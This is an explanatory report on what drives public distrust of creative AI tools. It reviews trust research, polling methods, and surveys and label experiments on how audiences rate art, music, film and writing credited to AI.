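# What drives public distrust of creative AI tools: evidence from surveys and experiments

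## What is distrust of a creative AI tool, and how do researchers measure it?

A creative AI tool is software that generates images, music, text or video from a user's instructions, called a prompt. A prompt is often a few words of ordinary language, and the result can arrive within seconds. Developers train these tools on very large collections of existing work. An image generator, for example, learns patterns from millions of pictures that its developer copied from the open web, then produces new pictures in similar styles. In 2022, three image generators, DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, let people with no training in art make elaborate pictures by typing.

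An early public fight over creative AI tools began at the Colorado State Fair in August 2022. Jason M. Allen, who ran a tabletop game studio, used Midjourney to produce a picture called *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place and $300 in the contest for emerging digital artists. Roose (2022) reported in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* that Allen had entered the work under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney" and that the category allowed any digital technique. The two judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program, but both said afterwards that they would have given Allen the prize anyway. The news still set off a furious reaction on Twitter.

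Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023) reports that the fair began requiring entrants in 2023 to disclose whether they had used an AI generator, which Allen called a "discriminatory mark". Allen also went to court over the picture's copyright. In January 2026, the US Copyright Office was still asking a federal judge to uphold its refusal to register the picture, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*.

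### Four objects of distrust

The people who were angry about the prize were angry about different things, and surveys often run these together.

Some had a low opinion of the work, or of the whole category of work. One person on Twitter saw in the prize nothing less than "the death of artistry". Others went for Allen personally. They accused Allen of cheating, or said that nobody becomes an artist by generating a picture. That is doubt about the person who used AI, and it can survive any amount of admiration for the picture. (Allen later reported trying 624 prompts before getting the effect, a reply to the charge of laziness that does nothing for someone who dislikes the result.)

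The digital artist RJ Palmer objected on moral grounds to how developers had built the tool, complaining that it was "explicitly trained on current working artists", most of whom did not know that their uploads were helping to train a competitor. Palmer also said that the tool "wants our jobs", which is a separate worry because a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures could still put illustrators out of work.

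People can also distrust the developer, doubting that the company tells the truth about its data, keeps its promises to artists, or cares how its product affects them. Roose's story barely mentions this kind of distrust. Allen said that artists should direct their anger at companies, but he meant the companies that replace artists with AI tools, which are the developers' customers.

A low opinion of a picture isn't, strictly speaking, distrust. But answers to a poll question such as "Do you trust AI art?" mix that opinion with the other three in unknown proportions, and those proportions matter for predicting what happens next. Better pictures might win over a person who finds the current ones ugly, but they would not win over Palmer and might make things worse.

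### Why distrust is more than missing trust

Research on people and AI mostly treats trust as an attitude. A person who trusts a system expects it to help with some goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Distrust is the expectation that the system will fail, deceive or do harm. Someone who has never heard of Midjourney neither trusts nor distrusts it. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, called trust and distrust "contraries but not contradictories", with neutral space between them. In a book reviewed in Metapsychology's *How To Be Trustworthy*, Katherine Hawley adds that declining to rely on someone is not the same as distrusting them. For example, a painter might ignore image generators simply because she enjoys painting.

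Researchers disagree about whether one person can have high trust and high distrust toward the same thing at once. Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill describe the dispute in *Trust and distrust*. Roy Lewicki and colleagues argued in 1998 that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, which gives four combinations: indifference (both low), confidence (only trust high), suspicion (only distrust high), and a wary mixture (both high). David Schoorman and colleagues replied in 2007 that they could find no credible evidence for this. They argued that people appear to hold both attitudes because they trust the same party with one task and not with another. For example, an illustrator might trust a generator to produce a usable background and distrust it to draw hands, which looks like two ordinary judgements about two tasks.

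Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether distrust of AI is simply low trust, using 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. The system worked well in one video and failed badly in the other (the faulty chatbot said, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000). After each video, participants filled in a standard questionnaire with seven items about trust and five about distrust. If distrust were simply low trust, a single underlying score should account for all twelve answers. A single score fitted the answers poorly and two scores fitted much better, although even the two-score model missed one of the team's own benchmarks for good fit. The correlation between the two scores was −0.70, so people high on trust were usually low on distrust, with plenty of exceptions.

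Scharowski and colleagues raise an alternative explanation themselves. The distrust items are the negatively worded ones, and such items sometimes cluster together only because people misread or skim them. Saunders and colleagues used a method less exposed to this problem. They had 56 employees of two British public bodies sort cards naming feelings about changes at work, then interviewed them about their choices. The sorting gave little evidence that people felt strong trust and strong distrust together, but in the interviews people described the two as different sets of expectations. Neither study was about art. Together they support keeping a neutral category, and they suggest that a person with both high trust and high distrust is more a theoretical possibility than a common type.

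The neutral category matters when reading polls because people who don't trust a tool may not distrust it either. Suppose 60% of respondents answer "no" when a pollster asks whether they trust AI-made music. Some of them suspect it defrauds musicians, while others have never knowingly heard any and see no reason to vouch for it. To tell these groups apart, a pollster has to ask about suspicion directly. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, sorting Reddit posts into trust, distrust, both and neither.

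### Polls, label experiments and records of choice

Polls are the obvious way to find out how many people hold a view. They can also show which groups hold it more often and, if the pollster repeats the question in the same words, whether it is spreading. But polls record what people say when their answers have no consequences for them, and many respondents may be picturing quite different things when they answer the same question.

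Polls are much weaker evidence about what causes distrust. If a survey found that people who have used an image generator distrust such tools less than people who have not, three explanations could fit the result. Using the tool might reduce distrust, or distrust might keep people from trying it. Younger people might also both use the tools more and distrust them less, without use having any effect on distrust. An analyst can account for age by comparing users and non-users of the same age, but can do this only for traits the survey measured. Asking people for their reasons helps a little, but people are sometimes wrong about their reasons, and it is easier to tell a pollster "it has no soul" than to admit "I felt stupid for liking it".

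A label experiment avoids the problem by assigning labels at random. Researchers show everyone the same work, but tell some people that a person made it and show others an AI label, a statement that AI made the work or helped make it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, taste, politics and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. Any gap in ratings beyond what chance would produce must then come from the label. This gap, called the label effect, is the change in people's ratings of an identical work when they are told that AI made it instead of a person. Nautilus' *We're Biased Against AI-Made Art* (2023) describes six such experiments with nearly 3,000 participants, in which researchers randomly attached labels to 28 images and asked for ratings of qualities such as skill, monetary value and complexity.

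Label experiments are artificial. A participant who reads "made by AI" above a picture and then rates it for skill may well guess what the study is about, and few people meet pictures this way in ordinary life. The results also depend on how the question is asked. In the experiments that Nautilus describes, the gap in perceived value was smaller when participants did not have to compare human and AI work directly. A plain label experiment also cannot show which of the four objections the label set off. The label might have suggested low effort or stolen training data, or triggered a dislike of technology companies. To separate these, researchers have to vary them too, for instance by telling some participants that the artists whose work trained the tool had agreed and been paid.

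Records of what people choose (streams, sales, contest results) have the opposite strengths. They capture real behaviour, which often involves spending money or time, but they don't show why people chose as they did, and in many cases the people choosing didn't know that AI was involved. At the Colorado fair in 2023, for example, when disclosure had become compulsory, 19 of the 55 digital entries used AI, and only one of the 19 placed, taking third prize in the professional division. The judges may have marked down disclosed AI work, or the AI entries may have been worse, since a tool that lets anyone produce a picture in an afternoon probably attracts some people who put in little effort. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. A choice experiment with randomly assigned labels and participants spending real money could do so, and would combine some of the strengths of both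 methods, but it takes more work.

### Who answers the questions

A poll's results also depend on how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability sample, nearly every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. To get one, American pollsters usually draw home addresses or telephone numbers at random, as Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* explains, and then invite the people they reach to join a panel that answers online. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers. Survey firms draw respondents from it, often in proportions that match the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Opt-in samples are cheaper and faster to collect, and much of the research on AI art uses them.

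Matching on age and region does not make volunteers typical in other respects. Pew compared three opt-in surveys and three surveys from probability-based panels with figures from large government surveys, and the average error was about twice as large in the opt-in samples. According to *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024), estimates for some subgroups in the opt-in surveys remained highly inaccurate even after statistical weighting. The size of the error for opinions about AI art is unknown because no government survey records the true figure.

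Probability samples also have a problem, because random selection helps only if the selected people respond, and most now don't. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that using a probability sample is no longer a reliable sign that a survey is accurate. They work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of survey, so they have an interest in the matter, but non-response is a real problem.

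The choice of sample matters less for label experiments, because assigning volunteers to two labels at random still allows a fair comparison between the groups. However, people who don't join panels might not react as strongly.

A newer worry is that some online respondents are not people. The political scientist Sean Westwood warned that language models can imitate human respondents, evade detection and tilt results (Euronews, 2025). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that the warning is overstated, though one of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. Prolific also paid for the most useful count so far, in which fewer than 1% of around 4,800 responses from twelve firms looked machine-written, against about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth (Retraction Watch, *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*,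 2026). If the count is right, the choice of survey firm can matter more than the general threat.

### Preregistration and the size of an effect

A study with many measures can find an effect by chance. If an AI label had no effect, and a researcher tested it on ten unrelated rating scales using the usual one-in-twenty threshold for a chance result, the probability of at least one false "finding" would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To guard against this, researchers can preregister a study by filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in a public registry before they collect the data, so that readers can compare the plan with the paper. Scharowski and colleagues preregistered a test of a single overall trust score, dropped it when the single score fitted badly, and had to explain why. Preregistration makes such changes visible, but it does not fix a badly designed study.

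Studies use different scales, and a difference of 0.4 points between two groups means little without knowing how much individual scores vary. The standardised effect size is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures that variation.

Take an invented experiment. One group reads that a person painted a picture and rates it 4.6 on average, on a scale from one to seven. The other group reads that AI made the same picture and gives it 4.2. Individual scores in both groups have a spread of 1.2. The effect size is

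(4.6 − 4.2) / 1.2 = 0.33.

If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of the people in the human-label group score above the AI-label group's average. With no label effect, the figure would be 50%. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the human label gives the higher rating about 59% of the time. The difference is real but modest, and many people in the AI-label group liked the picture more than people in the other group did. A study that used a 100-point scale and found a gap of 6 points with a spread of 18 would also give 0.33, so the two results can be compared.

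Effect size is separate from statistical significance, which concerns whether chance could easily have produced the gap. With 5,000 people in each group, a difference of 0.05 points on the seven-point scale would pass the usual significance test, but its effect size is only 0.04, too small for artists to notice. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the invented effect of 0.33, a researcher needs roughly 140 people per group. Effect size also depends on how closely participants agree. If their answers had a smaller spread of 0.8, the same gap of 0.4 points would have given an effect size of 0.5.

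## How many people object to AI-made art, music and film?

About half of American adults (49%) say they would like a painting less if they really liked it and then learned that AI had made it. Another 48% say their view would not change, and 3% say they would like it more. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, which covers a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Unlike most polls about AI art, the survey used a probability sample. Fewer people objected to AI-made music. If a song they liked turned out to be made by AI, 38% would like it less and 58% would not change their view.

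Pew Research Center (2025) randomly assigned 2,505 people to the question about the painting and 2,518 to the one about the song, so the 11-point gap is too wide to be due to chance differences between the two groups. Pew did not ask why people reacted less negatively to the song. It drew the mildest reaction of the seven situations in the survey, which also included a politician's speech.

Respondents were predicting how they would react to an imaginary discovery, and "like it less" could mean anything from slight disappointment to disgust. Far more people also object to AI art when a pollster brings it up than name it themselves as their main worry about AI. In the same survey, Pew asked 1,515 people who considered AI's risks to society high to give their main reason in their own words. Of these, 4% mentioned harm to education or to art and artists, and 1% mentioned harm to creativity.

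### How the question changes the total

For music alone, a reader can find a poll to support almost any figure between 38% and 88%.

The entertainment data company Luminate asks people whether knowing that AI had produced some music would make them more or less interested in listening to it. Its *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) reports that in September 2025, 44% said less and 24% said more. *In an AI Age, People Still Want the Radio Star*, from the consultancy Bain, reports that 62% of US consumers were less likely to engage, or would not engage at all, with music that AI had generated "in whole or in part". The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) describes research by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe in which 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music in the abstract.

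| Survey | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Would like a song less on learning that AI created it | 38% |
| Luminate, September 2025 | Would be less interested in listening | 44% |
| Bain, 2025 | Less likely to engage, or would not engage at all | 62% |
| University of Dayton, 2026 | Prefer human-made music in the abstract | 88% |

Some of this spread must come from differences between the samples, but the questions also measure different things. For example, someone who prefers human-made music but doesn't mind playing an AI song would count towards the 88% but not the 38%.

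Pew's question also lets indifferent people answer "not change your views", and about half of respondents did. Many people also choose a middle answer in polls about AI in general. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys, all from probability samples. In Pew's 2026 survey, 37% chose a middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good. The negative share is nearly the same in both, so the middle answer may mostly attract people who would otherwise say something positive, though the questions differ in other ways and this is only a hint. With art, the middle answer seems to attract people who would otherwise be negative. Many who say Pew's painting wouldn't change their views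 would probably choose the human if they had to state a preference between human and machine.

The same survey answers can support opposite conclusions, depending on how indifference is counted. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026) reports Luminate's results from November and December 2025 on AI-generated instrumentals, which made 42% of music listeners uncomfortable, while 29% were comfortable and 30% were indifferent. Subtracting the uncomfortable from the comfortable gives a net score of −13. Schomer also adds the indifferent to the comfortable, which raises the score to +17, and suggests that listeners may be more open than hostile. That is a fair way to predict whether people will switch a song off, but it overstates approval, because someone who doesn't care how a backing track was made has not endorsed it.

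*entertAInment* (2025), a Princeton senior thesis on film and television, includes an experiment on question wording. Some respondents read about "AI" and others about "software that scans automatically", and their answers differed by nearly 13 percentage points. A poll with "AI" in the question therefore partly measures people's reaction to the word.

### Assisting artists or replacing them

The largest swings come from what the AI does. In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,106 US adult citizens from its opt-in panel about fifteen uses of AI in filmmaking. These are nine of them, from YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025):

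| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating subtitles | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Dubbing into other languages | 52% | 27% | 20% |
| Composing the musical score | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Generating all visuals and sound from a human-written script | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% | 18% |
| Re-creating dead actors | 18% | 59% | 23% |
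| Playing a role that a human would normally play | 18% | 65% | 17% |
| Replacing all actors with AI characters | 11% | 75% | 14% |

Someone who wants to know how many Americans object to AI in film can truthfully answer 17% or 75%.

In the lower half of this table, 42% of respondents called it unacceptable for AI to generate all of a film's visuals and sound, while 75% of the same respondents rejected replacing all the actors. This is odd, because a film made entirely of AI-generated visuals and sound has no actors in it. Some respondents may have pictured a cartoon. But the first question mentions a human writer and the second mentions the actors who would lose their parts, so it seems likely that many people were responding to whichever human the question mentioned.

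Luminate's film results follow much the same order. *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) reports positive net scores for sound effects (+11), visual effects (+10), animation (+7) and dubbing (+2). Respondents were most uncomfortable with digital replicas of actors and wholly synthetic actors. In music, Schomer reports that the scores fall from −13 for instrumentals to −19 for lyrics, −25 for a new song in an AI voice and −27 for a new song in the style of a human artist. Listeners are a little more uncomfortable with songs that imitate a particular musician than with songs that AI composed from scratch (−22).

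In the Princeton thesis, 611 ordinary viewers and 48 entertainment professionals ranked 19 uses of AI by acceptability. The survey used a method called MaxDiff, in which people see a few options at a time and pick the most and least acceptable, so they can't simply approve or reject everything. Uses with a human in charge ranked far above those where AI worked alone, in every demographic group.

For *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman surveyed 150 Americans through Prolific. Each person named a favourite work of art (answers included *The Starry Night*, *Hamilton* and *Gilmore Girls*) and then imagined learning that AI had made it with no human involvement. Just over 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings would not change, and nearly 5% said they would like it more. The 62% is well above Pew's 49%, as one would expect when the work is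 a favourite and the question rules out human involvement. With 150 people, the margin of error is about eight points, before accounting for any bias from recruiting through Prolific.

Béchard and Kreiman also asked whether people who use AI to make art are artists. The largest group, 42%, said yes, but only if the person gives the AI significant guidance. Another 13% said yes without that condition, 31% said no and 13% were unsure. People in the largest group can't answer a poll question about "AI art" without knowing what the user did. Some of them might count the 624 prompts Jason Allen used for his Colorado fair entry as significant guidance.

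People who object to a use of AI in film do not necessarily lose interest in watching the result. In YouGov's survey, 65% called it unacceptable for an AI character to play a human's role, but 53% said an AI-generated character would make them less interested in watching a live-action film. The National Research Group, which does audience research for Hollywood, found a similar gap in a survey reported by TheWrap. Almost three in five people thought it unacceptable for a studio to release a film that AI had written from scratch, and 56% said AI actors would never be as good as human ones. But the largest group generally said AI would make no difference to their interest when asked about various kinds of content.

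Firms like these ask about acceptance and interest because their customers need to know what they can sell. Hub Research's *2025 AI & Audiences* (2026), which draws on interviews with 2,500 US consumers, argues that efficiency is pointless if audiences reject the content. These questions are sensible for a studio, but they can miss people who think AI wrongs artists and will watch the film anyway.

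### Has opposition grown?

In the spring of 2026, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, an NPR story published by Michigan Public, reported that listeners liked AI music "less and less". The evidence came from Luminate's quarterly survey of about 2,000 people aged 13 and over, matched to the census on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Among those who had heard of generative AI, net interest in AI-made music fell from −13 in May 2025 to −20 in November.

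Other waves of the survey make the trend look different. Luminate's net score had already reached −20 in September, with 44% less interested and 24% more interested, so the whole fall happened over the summer. By July 2026, according to Interspace Music's *Luminate Study*, 38% were less interested and 28% more interested. That brought the net score back up to −10, slightly better than where the series began.

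If these were random samples of around 1,750 people, chance could shift the net score by about five points between waves. The fall of seven points is probably real, and the later rise of ten very probably is, but the difference between May 2025 and July 2026 could easily be due to chance. Ipsos, another polling company, has tracked for a couple of years whether Americans want humans or AI to create what they read, watch and hear. Its *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI* also describes little change, even as AI content has multiplied.

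The indifferent share stayed the same across the 2025 waves, but this doesn't show that people moved straight from a positive view to a negative one, as Schomer concluded. The share would also have stayed the same if some people had gone from positive to indifferent while an equal number went from indifferent to negative. Luminate also didn't ask people why they had changed their minds. Schomer suggested to NPR that musicians' campaigns against AI, fatigue with the technology and young people's worries about jobs might have contributed. If so, something must have offset their effect by the following summer.

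### Young adults, teenagers and older people

In Pew's survey, young adults object most. Among people under 30, 66% would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. For the song, the figures are 53% and 26%.

Luminate's 2025 results show the opposite pattern. In November, net interest in AI-made music was −38 among baby boomers and −16 among the youngest respondents (Gen Z and Gen Alpha teenagers combined). The Princeton thesis also found younger people more open than older people to creative uses of AI.

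Teenagers and young adults differ sharply in their views of AI-made entertainment. Luminate's July 2026 results separate the two groups. For music, Interspace Music reports net scores of +19 among 13- to 17-year-olds, −29 among 18- to 24-year-olds and −3 among people aged 25 to 44. Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026) reports an even wider gap between the two youngest groups, 58 points, for AI-written films and AI-generated social media content. Pew surveys only adults, so its under-30 group excludes the more enthusiastic teenagers. Teenagers make up a small part of a sample like Luminate's, and a net score from, say, 150 of them would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Gaps of 48 and 58 points are too large to be chance, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

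This doesn't explain why over-55s are the most negative group in Luminate's 2026 results, while roughly the same age group is the least negative in Pew's. The difference may come from the questions. Luminate asks whether people would want to listen to AI music, and older people may not want to. Pew asks how people would feel if they learned that AI had made a song they already liked. The same older people might not mind, while a 22-year-old who spends hours a day online might feel tricked.

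YouGov's results only partly fit that explanation. Respondents under 30 were the most likely to call an AI-composed score unacceptable, at 60% against 39% of those 65 and over, and they also objected more to AI visual effects (32% against 11%). But 46% of them accepted using AI to make an actor look younger, compared with 31% of the oldest group. The youngest and oldest groups were both more opposed to replacing all actors with AI than people aged 30 to 44 were.

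Pew's results deserve the most weight here because of how it recruits respondents. Opt-in polls, whose respondents volunteer, can be very inaccurate, especially for young adults. Roser cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked its own panel the same question. It is reasonable to conclude that American adults under 30 are more likely than people their grandparents' age to think less of a work they liked once they learn that AI made it, but not that they are more hostile to AI-made work in general.

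Pew also found differences by race and ethnicity. 54% of White adults would like the painting less, compared with 49% of Asian, 40% of Hispanic and 34% of Black adults. Age can't explain this pattern, because White Americans are older on average and older people in Pew's survey objected less. YouGov found the same order when it asked about a film with an AI character. 56% of White respondents said they would be less interested, compared with 46% of Hispanic and 39% of Black respondents, though fewer than 150 Black people answered and a quarter of them were unsure. Neither pollster asked respondents to explain their answers.

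### Polls outside the United States

In the largest survey on the subject, interviewers for the European Commission questioned 26,319 people across the 27 EU countries in February and March 2025, mostly face to face at home. They asked whether people agreed with the statement "You generally prefer human-made content to AI-generated content". The Commission's *Europeans’ attitudes towards culture* (2025) puts the share who agreed at 81% in its text but 77% in its table of demographic groups. The country results fit the higher figure, since only Romania (75%) and Italy (76%) were below 79%. Sweden was highest, at 94%.

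The four-in-five figure is hard to compare with Pew's 49% because the statement asked about a preference and there was no neutral answer. People also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, so the comparison between groups is more useful than the total. Unlike in the American data, agreement varied little by age, at 78% among people aged 15 to 24 and 74% among those 55 and over. It differed more by education, with 85% of people who had stayed in education until at least age 20 preferring human-made content, against 65% of those who had left by 15.

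The preference for human work was also strong in some countries where few people use the tools. In Sweden, 11% said they often used generative AI to make art, music or writing, compared with 48% in Poland, where the preference for human work was among the lowest (79%). Low use could be a cause of the preference or a result of it.

The closest match to Pew's song question comes from Australia, where the survey company Conjointly asked 1,351 adults in March 2026 how they would feel if they found out that AI had been involved in making a song they liked. Conjointly's *Nearly half of Australians would enjoy a song less* (2026) reports that 46% would enjoy it less and 10% would enjoy it more. Among people under 30, 52% would enjoy it less, almost exactly Pew's figure for young Americans. Australians as a whole were somewhat more negative than Americans, even though the question included songs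 that AI had only helped to make. The nine months between the surveys, or the difference in samples, could explain this.

CNews' *Более половины россиян против применения ИИ в искусстве* (2026) reports on a Russian poll, among the most recent, that the music service KION Music ran with the technology site Hi-Tech Mail in November 2026. Of the respondents, 59% opposed the use of AI in art, according to Sostav's *59% опрошенных россиян выступают против использования ИИ в искусстве* (2026), and 93% thought that works made with neural networks should carry a label. Sostav's headline, "59% of Russians surveyed", is more careful than CNews' "more than half of Russians", because the poll may well have reached mainly the two companies' own audiences. Even if those audiences are unusually comfortable with technology, most respondents opposed AI in art.

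## How much does an AI label lower the rating of the same work?

Pew asked respondents to imagine liking a painting and then learning that AI had made it. In label experiments, people rate a real picture or story after reading who supposedly made it. The AI label lowers ratings in most of these experiments, usually by a small amount, but it can have a much larger effect on what people think a work should cost.

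### Inside a label experiment

Horton, White and Iyengar at Columbia University ran the six experiments that Nautilus described. The third illustrates their method. They told 405 people that two paintings were for sale at a private gallery, which the researchers had invented along with its catalogue numbers. Everyone saw the same two images in the same order, but the text with each image randomly credited either a painter called Jamie Kendricks or a computer program that "imagines and paints images entirely of its own accord". Participants rated each painting from one to seven on qualities such as colour, complexity and skill, and then suggested a price.

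People who read the AI label suggested lower prices for both paintings and thought the maker was less skilled and talented. They did not reliably rate the paintings as less colourful or complex.

Random assignment lets the team attribute such gaps to the label. Each participant has two possible ratings of the same painting: H after reading the human label, and A after reading the AI label. The label's effect on her is A − H. Nobody can observe this directly, because reading one label could influence how she rates the painting under the other. But because participants are assigned labels at random, the two groups' average ratings are good estimates of the average H and the average A for everyone in the experiment. Subtracting the average H from the average A therefore estimates the label's average effect.

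However, this result reflects the exact wording of the labels. One names a person, Jamie Kendricks, while the other presents the program as working alone. A label reading "Jamie Kendricks, using Midjourney" might produce a different gap. When researchers compare an AI label with a human label, the human label may also be raising ratings while the AI label lowers them. Researchers need a third group that sees no label to help separate the two effects.

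Researchers have used this method on more than paintings. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) lists label effects in music, in the credibility of news headlines, in ratings of abstract paintings at an art fair, and in brain responses to paintings. In the four experiments in *Defending humankind*, with 1,708 participants, people also liked the same artwork less when its label credited AI.

### Side-by-side comparisons make the gap bigger

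In their first experiment, Horton, White and Iyengar showed 119 people 28 images, half labeled as AI-made and half as human-made. On average, people rated the images with AI labels 0.18 points lower on a seven-point scale. The gap was 0.30 points for skill and 0.45 for how expensive the image seemed. More than 70% of participants said they couldn't have told the two kinds of image apart without the labels.

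The team reports an effect size of 0.51 for this experiment, which sounds large for a gap of 0.18 points. Everyone rated images under both labels, so the team divided the gap by how much it varied from person to person, which was about 0.35 points. The standardised effect size used elsewhere divides the gap by the spread of individual scores. That spread was about 1.2 in the team's pilot study, which would make the effect roughly 0.15. A reader who compares the 0.51 with a figure from an experiment with separate groups will think the label had a much larger effect than it did.

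The second experiment gave each of 415 people only one kind of information. Some saw every image with an AI label, some saw no labels, and others were told that the set was a mixture but not which images were which. The AI label still lowered ratings of skill and expense compared with no label, but the differences in complexity and colourfulness were no longer reliable. People were also less likely to count the AI-labelled images as art, although 87% of those who saw only AI labels still accepted the vast majority as art.

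So side-by-side comparison seems to enlarge the gap, and the next three experiments found one reason. In the key comparison, two groups saw the same painting with a human label, but the painting before it had a human label for one group and an AI label for the other. The group that had seen the AI label first rated the second painting higher. In the third experiment, the increase was in ratings of qualities such as colour and complexity. In the fourth and fifth, which were preregistered and had 789 and 709 participants, it was in ratings of creativity.

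When people see human-labelled and AI-labelled work side by side, part of the rating gap arises because ratings of the human-labelled work rise, not because ratings of the AI-labelled work fall. This is fairly good news for human artists, whose work may look more creative in a world with AI art in it. Experiments in which each person sees only one label are therefore better for measuring the harm done by an AI label. However, galleries and streaming services do put works next to each other, which is an argument for side-by-side experiments. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025), 250 people used rating scales and 102 people chose between two works, and a preference for human art showed up more clearly in the choices. Rating scales may not be sensitive enough to detect some real preferences.

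In the sixth experiment, with 527 people, the AI label cut the estimated production time by 77% and the suggested price by 62%, a much larger fall than in ratings. The falls in price and rating aren't directly comparable, because the seven-point rating scale stops at one and most people answer near the middle. Someone might also find a painting lovely but suggest a low price because they think the program could quickly make a thousand more.

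Horton, White and Iyengar ran their first two experiments in 2017 and 2018, years before DALL-E 2 and Midjourney reached the public. The label effect therefore cannot be only a reaction to the disputes over image generators that began in 2022.

### What the visual art studies show together

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Alwin de Rooij of Tilburg University did this for visual art in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025). According to Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, de Rooij searched for experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024 and extracted 191 effect sizes. One study can supply several, for example if its participants rated both beauty and skill. The three main averages draw on 159 of them:

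| Part of the experience | Examples | Studies | Effect sizes | Average effect of AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Colour, shape | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
| Emotion and valuation | Beauty, liking, awe | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
| Meaning | Creativity, profundity, skill | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. All three averages were statistically significant. The perception average is the most surprising, because it implies that people who believe AI made a picture see its colours differently, or at least describe them differently. It is also the least reliable, because it rests on six studies and the Columbia experiments found an effect on colourfulness only when people compared the two labels directly.

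The larger effect on meaning fits the Columbia results better, because ratings of skill were among those the AI label lowered most. A label about the maker would plausibly change judgements of the maker's skill and intentions more than judgements of how the picture looks.

The results varied between studies more than chance would explain, even after de Rooij allowed for several moderators (conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect). De Rooij concluded that the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people respond to art. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how a particular audience would rate a particular picture. The AI label lowered ratings of meaning less, and ratings of emotion more, for pictures of recognisable things than for abstract art.

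The label's effect also varied with age, but here the experiments seem to contradict Pew. Dolan reports that older participants reacted more strongly against the AI label, whereas in Pew's survey adults under 30 most often said they would like the painting less. Young people may predict a harsher reaction than they actually have. Some of the apparent age difference could also come from where the experiments took place. Meta-analyses usually compare the average ages of whole studies, and university laboratories tend to recruit students while online panels reach older people. Online experiments also produced stronger effects than those in laboratories and galleries.

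De Rooij's main worry is that the labels in many of the studies presented AI as an autonomous artist, as the Jamie Kendricks experiment did, when artists mostly use AI as a material or tool. De Rooij told Dolan that this picture of machines replacing artists could provoke a stronger reaction than real AI-assisted art would.

Any average of published studies may also be too large because of publication bias. Researchers are more likely to write up a clear label effect than a null result, and journals are more likely to accept it. Analysts often check for this bias by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, so a shortage of small studies with weak or opposite results suggests that some went unpublished. The check is harder to interpret when the true effect varies between studies, as it does here. A small gallery experiment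 and a large online one could get different results even if every study had been published. The best protection is a large series in which researchers register every experiment beforehand and report them all. The published summary of de Rooij's collection doesn't mention such a series, but there is one for creative writing.

### Sixteen experiments on stories and poems

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans) reports 16 preregistered experiments conducted with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Each participant read one poem or story and was told either that AI had written it or that a person had. In most of the experiments, that person was described only as "a participant in a prior study", so an author's fame didn't raise the ratings of work labeled as human.

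The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. A story that would otherwise have received five out of seven would lose about 0.3 points. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, reports a significant fall in 14 of the 16 experiments and a standardised effect size of 0.24. With an effect of that size, a random reader from the human-label group gives a higher rating than one from the AI-label group about 57% of the time.

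Raj, Berg and Seamans spent much of the project trying to make the penalty go away:

| What they changed | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First or third person, verse or prose, emotional tone | No consistent change |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
| Asking for a judgement of artistry or of objective quality | No change |
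| Showing readers an article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities first | No change |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and other human details | Larger in one experiment, no change in four others |
| Describing the AI as a tool or a collaborator | About the same as for AI alone |

The results for the aliens and the humanised AI show why it helps to repeat experiments. One striking result suggested that giving an AI a human name backfires, and a team that stopped there could have published that conclusion. Raj and colleagues ran the experiment twice more, with similar or stronger wording, and did not find the effect again.

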